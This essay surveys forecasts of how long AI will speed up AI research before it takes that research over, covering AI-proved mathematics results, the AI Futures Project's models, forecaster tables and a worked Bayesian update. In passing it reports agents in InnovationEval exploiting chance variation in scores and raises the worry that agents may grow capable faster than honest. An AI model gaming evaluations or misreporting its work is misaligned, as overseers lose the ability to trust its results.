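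In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can blow up without an outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes heavy use of AI and a strategy that specialists had expected might work, in which a computer builds an approximate solution and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one. On the same day, Tao reported a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had generated the proof with an internal AI model, and it existed only in Lean, so mathematicians still had to work out its strategy.

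It is hard to tell how much people contributed to such results. Outsiders do not know whether the model would have found the November proofs without Buckmaster and Alpöge. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts how even OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes solution, announced in September, set off a debate over how much credit belonged to people.

### Finding proofs is not all of mathematics

The length of the centaur phase in mathematics depends on what counts as mathematics. If it means proving statements people have already written down, AI went from useful assistant to working largely alone in about 6 to 13 months. The shorter figure runs from early 2026 to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, and the longer one from early autumn 2025 to the October release. Even by this definition, "largely alone" overstates what the AI could do, because it failed on about nine problems in ten, and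 a person working with it might have solved some of those.

The phase has not ended if mathematics means everything mathematicians do. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a computer-checked proof gives certainty but may leave mathematicians without the understanding they want. They also count forming new concepts, asking new questions and connecting distant areas as part of the field. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to mathematics and decide what they want to happen. Choosing what is worth proving would then remain a human task because people wanted to keep it, even if AI could do it. AI companies have less reason to keep such a task for people if doing so slows them down.

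Some mathematicians have also supported the idea of a long partnership between humans and AI. A chapter of podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Tao is titled "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer".

dynomight's experience is a useful check on Amdahl's law. AI could do in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, yet it made dynomight only about 50% more productive overall. Thinking up theorems, writing and reorganising still took time. A labour multiplier of 1.5 implies that AI was doing at most a third of the work unaided. dynomight thinks a new way of working could go much faster with a person still involved, so 1.5 may reflect old habits as well as the limits of AI. It is one person's estimate, but it illustrates how AI can work almost alone on one part of a job while uplift on the whole job stays small.

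### Patel's forecast for AI research

Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but changed that forecast because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (by late 2028), and possibly within a couple of months (by early 2027). Patel also expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. If Anthropic doubled its pace in autumn 2026, these dates put autonomy a few months to about two years later.

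Patel begins with how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do so.

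Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want ideas they can understand, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make models better, even if nobody can explain why they work. Trying thousands of possibilities would therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department. Patel also thinks much AI progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because its main ingredient, attention, was already known.

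Patel is in effect arguing that more attempts can make up for weaker research taste. This again depends on being able to tell which attempts worked.

### Whether AI research has cheap, certain checks

Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that improving a score is easier than first turning a vague goal, such as general intelligence, into a measure that a model cannot game. Wu considers defining that measure most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) points to held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. Patel also suggests timing how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 texts could work out general relativity.

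Held-out loss is a good measure, but it is not like a proof checker. The table compares the checks available in each field.

| Work | Usual check | Cost of the check | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing chess moves | Results of games | Hours of play or less | Little, after enough games |
| Proving a stated theorem | Lean | Computing time, but no experiments | Whether the theorem matters |
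| Adjusting a training method | Held-out loss of a small model | A training run of some hours | Whether the gain survives in a large model |
| Choosing a research direction | Results of later, larger models | Months of work and many chips | Whether the idea or its execution was at fault |

A correct proof stays correct, but a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. A modest gain in a small model can also grow with scale, as the transformer's did. Scores also vary by chance between runs, and the agents in InnovationEval exploited this variation.

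Patel has a good reply, which is that improvements can apply far beyond the tasks they were developed on. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, yet both proved widely useful. So a company may not need a perfect measure of general ability if gains on several imperfect measures usually go together. Patel also describes a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the main stage of learning from text, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from filtering the data and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

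It is unclear how far the skills behind the mathematical results carry over to other work. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI did not explain its procedure. The system might be a step towards general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where results can be checked with certainty. Marcus adds that nothing is known about the failure rate, but the number of problems attempted gives a rough estimate. Still, without knowing the procedure, outsiders cannot judge whether a company could repeat it for AI research.

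Mathematics also had a large stock of precisely stated open problems, some decades old. The October release drew on the work people had already done to pose them. A company can always ask its agents to lower held-out loss, but it has no comparable list of research directions.

The parts of AI research most likely to follow mathematics are therefore those with quick, reliable tests, such as making finished models run faster or adjusting known training methods. AI could take over these parts within about a year of becoming useful at them, but need much longer for work with slow, ambiguous results. In Kwa's model, the share of research automated would then rise steeply at first and more slowly later, as it does when v halves at f = 0.9. If Patel is right that the work with slow, ambiguous results is a small or dispensable part of AI research, the slowdown would be brief.

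### How little two cases can settle

Kwa's curve gives a centaur phase of 2.7 to 7.5 years without feedback. The phase was longer in chess and shorter in theorem proving, but two cases this far apart provide almost no information about a typical length. If it lasted 15 years in chess and nine months in theorem proving, the geometric mean is about 3.4 years, which is within Kwa's range. However, a standard 95% confidence interval for that mean, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from under a second to more than 600 million years.

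Even that calculation treats chess and mathematics as a random sample, but people discuss them because AI succeeded so strikingly in both. The sample leaves out fields where AI has helped for years without replacing anyone. The end points are also choices, and someone who counted all of mathematics would consider the second case unfinished.

Chess and theorem-proving both have conclusive checks that much of AI research lacks, so more cases like these would not fix the main problem. The two cases do justify allowing for a gap outside Kwa's range in either direction. A better comparison would be a field where a result takes months to judge and experts may still disagree afterwards.

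## Comparing published forecasts

Published forecasts imply gaps between uplift and autonomy ranging from a few months to more than a decade. Few forecasters predict the gap itself. Most give a date or probability for some form of autonomy but no date for uplift, so anyone comparing the forecasts has to supply an uplift date themselves.

Where a forecast gives no uplift date, the table below uses autumn 2026, when Anthropic had probably about doubled its pace. A dagger (†) marks anything inferred rather than stated by the forecaster. This section introduces two of the forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In a November 2026 debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

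| Forecast | Uplift milestone and date | Autonomy milestone and date | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Software progress 5 times as fast, March 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, July 2027 | 4 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Overall progress 1.7 times as fast, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (easier definition), 2027 | 2 to 13 months† |
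| Todd, 2026 | Doubled pace, autumn 2026† | Anthropic's research close to fully automated, end of 2027 | About 1 year† |
| OpenAI's goals, 2026 | Automated research intern, September 2026 | Automated researcher under human supervision, March 2028 | At least 18 months† |
| Patel, November 2026 | Doubled pace, autumn 2026† | AI equal to the best human AI researchers, by late 2028 | Up to 2 years† |
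| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Doubled pace, autumn 2026† | Superhuman AI researcher, 2028† | 1 to 2 years† |
| Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spring 2026 | Doubled pace, autumn 2026† | Fully automated AI research, after 2028† | More than 2 years† |
| Cotra, April 2026 | Doubled pace, autumn 2026† | Parity, about 2030† | About 3.5 years† |
| Kwa of METR, February 2026 | Doubled pace, autumn 2026† | AI does 99% of research, 2032 | 5 to 6 years† |
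| Erdil, November 2026 | Doubled pace, autumn 2026† | Full automation, 2040 | About 13 years† |

Because most rows share a starting point, nearly all the variation in the last column comes from the autonomy dates. These dates are different kinds of estimate, since OpenAI's is a target while Kwa's and Erdil's are medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland's start from a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of possible later dates can make the median later than the most likely year.

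The forecasters also had different evidence. Greenblatt, Cotra and Kwa made the forecasts in the table before METR assessed Anthropic, and Cotra has since published the extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year. Averaging the column would therefore mix old information with new, and easy milestones with hard ones.

The table omits the pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute because it gives no date for autonomy. METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, about a threefold acceleration before 2029. Participants considered the acceleration more likely if AI mastered month-long projects. An AI that finishes such projects alone has already taken over a good deal of research, so participants seem to have linked a large acceleration to something fairly close to autonomy. That would make the gap between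 a tripled pace and autonomy short.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which has published and repeatedly revised its model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

In the coding stage, the model extends the trend in time horizons to the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. It slows the trend if chips, investment and staff grow more slowly, and speeds it up as AI accelerates research. It can also make each doubling easier than the last, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would in effect have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

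In the next stage, AI acquires research taste until it matches the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on three things:

- how much automated coding speeds up research, given the limits on experiment compute
- how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic
- how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows

This stage covers most of the gap between large uplift and autonomy. If AI's research taste is already close to a top researcher's when it takes over coding, the stage almost disappears.

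In the final stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better coding helps little at this point because a shortage of chips limits experiments. The pace depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, it did not. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling took less time than the last.

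The model's superhuman AI researcher milestone is easier to reach than the 2025 version, which required AI to work 30 times as fast as people. According to Lifland and colleagues, a company has roughly reached the new milestone when it would rather have only its AI than the world's best human researchers without AI. This resembles Cotra's parity, but with a better human team as the comparison, so a company could reach the milestone and still fail Cotra's 25% test.

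### A longer forecast, then a much shorter one

The December 2025 version moved full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. At Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder went from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced the five-year delay to these changes:

| Change in the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
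| New estimates, mainly of the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as a limit | 1 year |

The largest change corrected a mistake. In the old model, a lasting doubling of research productivity permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, even though ideas become harder to find.

The old model also predicted a large speed-up from AI well before AI could do all the coding. It assumed that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in multiples of effective compute, would bring half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder makes software progress 5 times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. The new model predicted smaller speed-ups at these intermediate stages, and about half of the difference came from fixing a bug in the old model.

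New evidence soon pulled the dates forward again:

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation, late 2029 | Full coding automation, 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation, mid-2028 | Full coding automation, mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

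In eleven months, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in 2032 to expecting automated research, a harder milestone, in 2027.

The April shift came partly from data and partly from judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) included new models and a faster trend, with Kokotajlo now thinking the time horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, compared with 5.5 before. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast for that milestone about six months earlier.

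In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to predict automated coding. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They subtract 1 from that multiplier, because a multiplier of 1 means no help, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs give this result:

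1. AI makes engineers 2 times as fast in August 2026, so the remainder is 1.
2. An Automated Coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20, so the remainder has to reach 19.
3. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings.
4. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The forecast date depends a good deal on the starting value. If engineers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring, the same method would give September 2027.

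The revenue, speed-up and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### Methods behind the November forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. From it, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and tried several ways of extending the trend to a superhuman AI researcher:

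| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speed-up of software research grows by an increasing factor per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for automated tasks keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Labour multiplier reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

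The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The ECI method gives July if we assume that AI provided no meaningful speed-up a year earlier, and December if we assume that the staff's own reports are accurate.

The five methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent forecasts would be. Several depend on the assumption that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, which outsiders cannot check. Two use self-reported figures from staff.

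The February date is the least secure. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate therefore selects a small and unusual set. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the model is wrong about how coding ability speeds up research, filtering will wrongly imply that AI's research taste is good.

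The evidence on AI systems' research taste is mixed. According to the AI Futures Project, in August Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But in InnovationEval, an agent gave up on a training technique that works.

Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only simulations in which the speed-up had been 1.2 in May. This moved the date later, because simulations that match only the November figure tend to have even faster recent growth. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

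### Assumptions behind a short gap

A forecast of about a year depends on the assumptions that feedback is strong and that the last tasks are not a major obstacle. Todd's extrapolation to the end of 2027 relies mainly on the second assumption.

A simple S-curve through Anthropic's figures would give an even earlier date. If the share of work that Claude led took seven months to rise from 1% to 26%, the ratio of that work to the rest grew 35-fold. At the same rate, Claude would lead half the work in October 2026 and 99% in July 2027. If the early figure had been 2%, the 99% date would move to October 2027. People still supervised the work that Claude led, so 99% on this measure would not be autonomy.

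A rapid rise in uplift is also evidence that the feedback is strong. In the December 2025 model, feedback was at least as strong as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, but in about 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. The share is higher because the settings that make AI useful early also make it improve itself faster later. Early uplift in this model therefore suggests a shorter gap as well as an earlier start. Kokotajlo was not sure the link holds, because if automation came late, companies would have far more chips by then and progress afterward could be extremely fast.

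### Assumptions behind a long gap

Greenblatt expects autonomy later because he thinks AI's research taste improves slowly. In spring 2026 he thought that this taste came mostly from pre-training, or from reinforcement learning on the particular kind of work, and that it carried over poorly between fields. He estimated that pre-training was progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. At the rate of improvement he saw then, AI was at least several years from using expensive experiments as well as top human experts do.

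He still expected uplift to grow. According to Redwood Research, much AI progress comes from research that needs few clever ideas, so fast engineers with mediocre research taste could speed it up greatly. AI might then carry out months of work alone while people supplied ideas and some of the judgement. This centaur phase would have a high labour multiplier and could last as long as AI's research taste lagged behind.

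Greenblatt has changed his probabilities as new models appeared. In an earlier interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave a 25% chance that AI could largely automate AI research within four years, and a 50% chance within eight. By early 2026 he gave about a 15% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and that spring he raised it to just under 30%. He did not raise it further because the models' new skills were mostly in work that AI could check for itself.

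In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI has sped up research, but by less than METR believes. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic's experiment compute had doubled relative to its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI. Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models.

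By contrast, OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of staff, which implies a labour multiplier of only about 1.3 in Tadepalli's calculation. That would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

That conversion probably understates AI's help, because the researchers compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. The full labour multiplier is 1.3 multiplied by whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 already gave. A pilot trial in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a larger difference between two models. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up a script gives quick, clear feedback, so the gain across all research is probably smaller.

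Google DeepMind's recent progress also makes Tadepalli doubt that AI assistance decides which company leads. DeepMind's public models have largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If AI assistance gave companies a compounding advantage, Tadepalli would expect the leaders to widen their lead. However, this comparison covers only public models, and Anthropic may have a larger lead in internal models.

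Erdil's date of 2040 for "full automation" would require even slower progress if it applied to AI research. But the term may cover far more than AI research, in which case Erdil could expect autonomy in AI research well before then. Suppose that, in Kwa's model, AI could do half of research work in late 2026 and 1/v were 4.2, the hardest case in Kwa's range. AI would then reach 99% in 2040 if effective compute grew about 4-fold a year, compared with Kwa's 13-fold for early 2026. If growth stayed at 13-fold, 1/v would have to be about 7.5 to give the same date, well outside Kwa's range. A date of 2040 for AI research therefore requires either that automation is very hard and growth slows sharply, or that some essential work is hard to automate in a way Kwa's curve leaves out.

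Halstead suggested in August that agents may become technically capable faster than they become honest and careful. People would then have to keep checking their work, and the trend in uplift could slow once reliability became the main limit.

### How the forecasts have done so far

Nobody can yet score forecasts of autonomy, but the dates of some uplift forecasts have passed. Those forecasts can be compared with an estimated progress multiplier of about 1.7 at Anthropic in autumn 2026, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.2.

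| Forecast | What it expected | Comparison with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | 1.7 in about April 2027 | About five months too late |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Under a 4% chance of 1.7 or more by November 2026, at its most aggressive settings | Much too low |
| Greenblatt | 1.15 to 1.3 by late 2026 | Too low, but partly within the plausible range |

The April 2027 date comes from running a model set to follow the scenario's trend, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains.

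The comparison treats Greenblatt's figures as progress multipliers. They would have missed by much more as labour multipliers. If Anthropic's pace had risen only to 1.3 times its earlier level, the low end of METR's range, the progress multiplier would be about 1.2 and Greenblatt would have been right. The August model's worst miss would also not have occurred. Most of the results in this comparison therefore depend on one uncertain measurement at one company.

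If METR's central figures are right, the AI Futures Project's corrections of December 2025 made its forecast of uplift less accurate. Mistakes that the project later recognised had raised the old model's estimate of the speed-up, but that estimate was closer to METR's figures than the new one. The new model may omit something that increases the speed-up, such as AI helping more with research taste or experiments than the project assumed.

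The group had also misjudged how uplift was developing. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90% in August, with uplift far behind most other measures. By November, uplift appeared to be ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal came from news about Anthropic, and some came from how little anyone could measure uplift before. A scenario can be roughly on schedule for revenue and benchmarks while forecasters know little about whether it is right on uplift.

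Adjusting a model by intuition has a mixed record too. Lifland has regularly added time to a model's output to allow for unknown errors, though such errors can also make a forecast too late. By December 2025, this had helped him with the *AI 2027* model, whose date for a superhuman coder looked too early. In August 2026, he again moved the date later, and Halstead lowered the model's probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. But by November, both expected automated research in 2027.

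Forecasters who extrapolated benchmarks mostly chose too shallow a slope. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on one panel: a three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
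| Superforecasters: $90 billion in combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like a Millennium Prize problem | September 2026 |

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Cotra made a similar choice in January 2026, predicting that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours at the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The long-run trend gave a little less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous model. The interval, 5.3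 to 66 hours, was too wide to settle the question, but Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative.

Fast progress on benchmarks has not always continued as forecasters expected. Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with the time horizon doubling every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. His larger mistake was to underestimate later progress on easily checked software work. He had expected time horizons on this work to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but by March 2026 he put the ratio at around 20. These unexpected gains are evidence for more uplift but much weaker evidence about autonomy, because they came in the work that needs the least taste.

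The leaders of AI companies instead expected events too early, though Todd considers this a small error. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Anthropic forecast what it calls powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt thought this unlikely in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The forecast date is near, and people still direct the company's research.

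## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

By spring 2027, it will be clear whether Anthropic was right to expect powerful AI by then, but a forecast that autonomy is five years away can't be scored until the 2030s, and the forecaster will probably have changed it several times before that. To test their reasoning sooner, forecasters can also predict what evidence they will see along the way.

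### A forecast that can be scored

Suppose the gap is the time from when Anthropic's pace doubles to when the company would pass Cotra's 25% test. The forecaster assigns a probability to each of three ranges: under two years, two to five years, and over five years, with the last including the chance that autonomy never comes.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such probabilities once the outcome is clear. It is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the result (1 for the range that came true, 0 for the others), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 30%, 40% and 30% would score 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.3², or 0.54, if the gap lasted three years, which falls in the 40% range. Equal odds on all three ranges would score 0.67.

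For each piece of evidence that might arrive in the next year, the forecaster also writes down how likely it would be in each range. Evidence about equally likely in all three ranges cannot change the forecast much, however striking it is.

Conversions between measures need the same treatment. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast for overall progress to double, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times. Anthropic thought doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which Redwood Research treats as a labour multiplier of about 40. If a reliable study found a multiplier of 10, a forecaster using 5 or 8 would conclude that progress had already doubled, while one using 40 would conclude that it was still far from doubling.

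### Observations that separate a long gap from a short one

| Observation | More likely if the gap is long | More likely if the gap is short | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's share of research decisions | People keep choosing directions and interpreting unclear results | Agents choose experiments, then whole projects | General descriptions, and Anthropic's figure for AI-led work |
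| Help on week-long projects | Agents do more of the work but still need regular correction | Agents finish most projects without help | OpenAI's success rates for tasks of up to eight hours |
| Finding a new method | Agents mostly rework known methods | Agents match human inventions they have never seen | Outside tests such as InnovationEval |
| Progress at fixed compute | Speeds up, then levels off | Keeps speeding up | Estimates from released models |
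| Hiring | Companies keep competing for research scientists | Companies stop hiring scientists as well as engineers | Rough counts from sites such as LinkedIn |
| Spending on staff and agents | Both keep growing | Spending on agents grows while spending on researchers falls | Some totals for computing power |

The first three observations are the most useful because they concern the work that still needs people. Uplift alone can also change progress, hiring and spending a great deal during a long centaur phase.

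Week-long projects require far more reliability than day-long tasks. If an agent needs help at random, on average once every five working days, it will finish only 37% of five-day projects unaided. To finish 90% of them, it could need help only about once every 47 working days. Strong benchmark scores do not guarantee this reliability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

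There may be little evidence of how well AI makes research decisions until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues describe a ladder of skills that runs from engineering to conducting experiments, then to having ideas and finally to setting strategy. Because data on the top rungs may come late, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Holding compute fixed rules out larger training runs as the cause, but not a new training technique.

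Hiring is easy to misread. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may keep their researchers, or hire more, until just before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring scientists would probably expect to automate engineering soon but not science.

The split of spending is also ambiguous evidence, because computing power can take a larger share of the budget when training runs grow or chips become more expensive. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people. The ratio would indicate how far managers trust the agents' research taste.

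### Metrics that companies could report

Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics to fill such gaps. Four of them concern oversight and misbehaviour by AI systems. The table lists the other ten, with the paper's ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

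| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| People alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff reports of AI use and speed-up | High | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
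| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing power among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing power's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Companies already publish many test scores and some staff surveys, and outsiders can estimate efficiency gains and staff numbers. Anthropic has also released a snapshot of how it allocates computing power. For most other evidence, the public depends on what companies choose to release.

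Comparing people, AI and mixed teams is the most direct way to measure the centaur phase. The result depends on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks, so a forecaster should check whether it holds across many kinds of research.

To measure AI's part in decisions, a company would survey staff after each major choice, such as launching a training run. Staff would report whether AI supplied the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. This metric bears most directly on who directs the research, but it is also among the hardest to collect and the most sensitive.

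Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers another way to track how much of the work people still do. It divides research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of a task but a person still supervises and approves the result, so a forecaster interested in autonomy should count the tasks rated 5.

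An average over such tasks can hide the automation of a crucial one. If AI could do 59 out of 60 tasks alone, automating the last would raise the share of automated tasks by less than two percentage points. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that removing a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics. The list could also miss a change if AI systems do research in ways that don't resemble human work.

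Governments rely on much the same evidence. In November 2026 the British government published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary, the letter drew on AISI's own tests and on internal company data. The figures included the share of Anthropic's research led by AI and the amount of agent labour at OpenAI. At the start of the year, OpenAI's agents did only half a workday of labour for each workday a researcher put in. Neither figure shows whether the research could continue without people.

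### A worked update

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. The forecaster begins with odds of 30%, 40% and 30%, chosen before learning of either finding.

The first finding is that the measured pace of progress has doubled. The forecaster had given this a 60% chance if the gap is short, because the strong feedback that shortens the gap also tends to bring early uplift. They had given it a 30% chance if the gap is long, because progress can be fast while people remain essential, and a new technique alone can double the pace.

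To revise the odds, the forecaster follows Bayes' rule:

1. Multiply each starting probability by the chance of the finding in that range. This gives 0.18, 0.16 and 0.09.
2. Add the results, which come to 0.43.
3. Divide each result by that total. The odds become 42%, 37% and 21%.

The total of 0.43 was the forecaster's overall probability of seeing a doubling, so it can itself be scored as soon as the measurement arrives.

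Next, agents fail to find a new method. The forecaster had put the chance of this at 90% if the gap is long and 40% if it is short, because even a short gap would leave agents up to two years to improve.

| | Under 2 years | 2 to 5 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of a measured doubling | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Odds after the doubling | 42% | 37% | 21% |
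| Chance that agents fail to find a new method | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Odds after both findings | 27% | 42% | 31% |

The two findings nearly cancel out. The pace of progress alone would have made a forecaster much more confident that the gap is short, while the tests of invention alone would have made them much less confident.

Time passing without autonomy is also evidence. Suppose the 27% is spread evenly over the first two years. If one year passes without autonomy and nothing else changes, half of that probability is eliminated, and rescaling the rest to total 100% gives 16%, 49% and 35%.

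### If the two findings share a cause

The calculation assumes that, for a gap of a given length, the doubling and the agents' failure are independent. But training on easily checked tasks could cause both, by raising benchmark scores quickly while leaving agents weak at invention.

A forecaster who believes this should find the failure less surprising after the doubling, even if the gap is short, because the company might soon learn to train invention as well. The chances of failure might then be 60%, 75% and 90%. The chances of the doubling don't change, since they already covered every possible cause.

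The final odds become 35%, 39% and 26%. The failure still counts against a short gap, but only about half as much as before.

### If the key evidence is secret

METR concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but the company redacted much of the evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the redacted evidence would justify the conclusion. If it would not, the forecaster assumes that METR had a 40% chance of reporting a doubling, regardless of the length of the gap.

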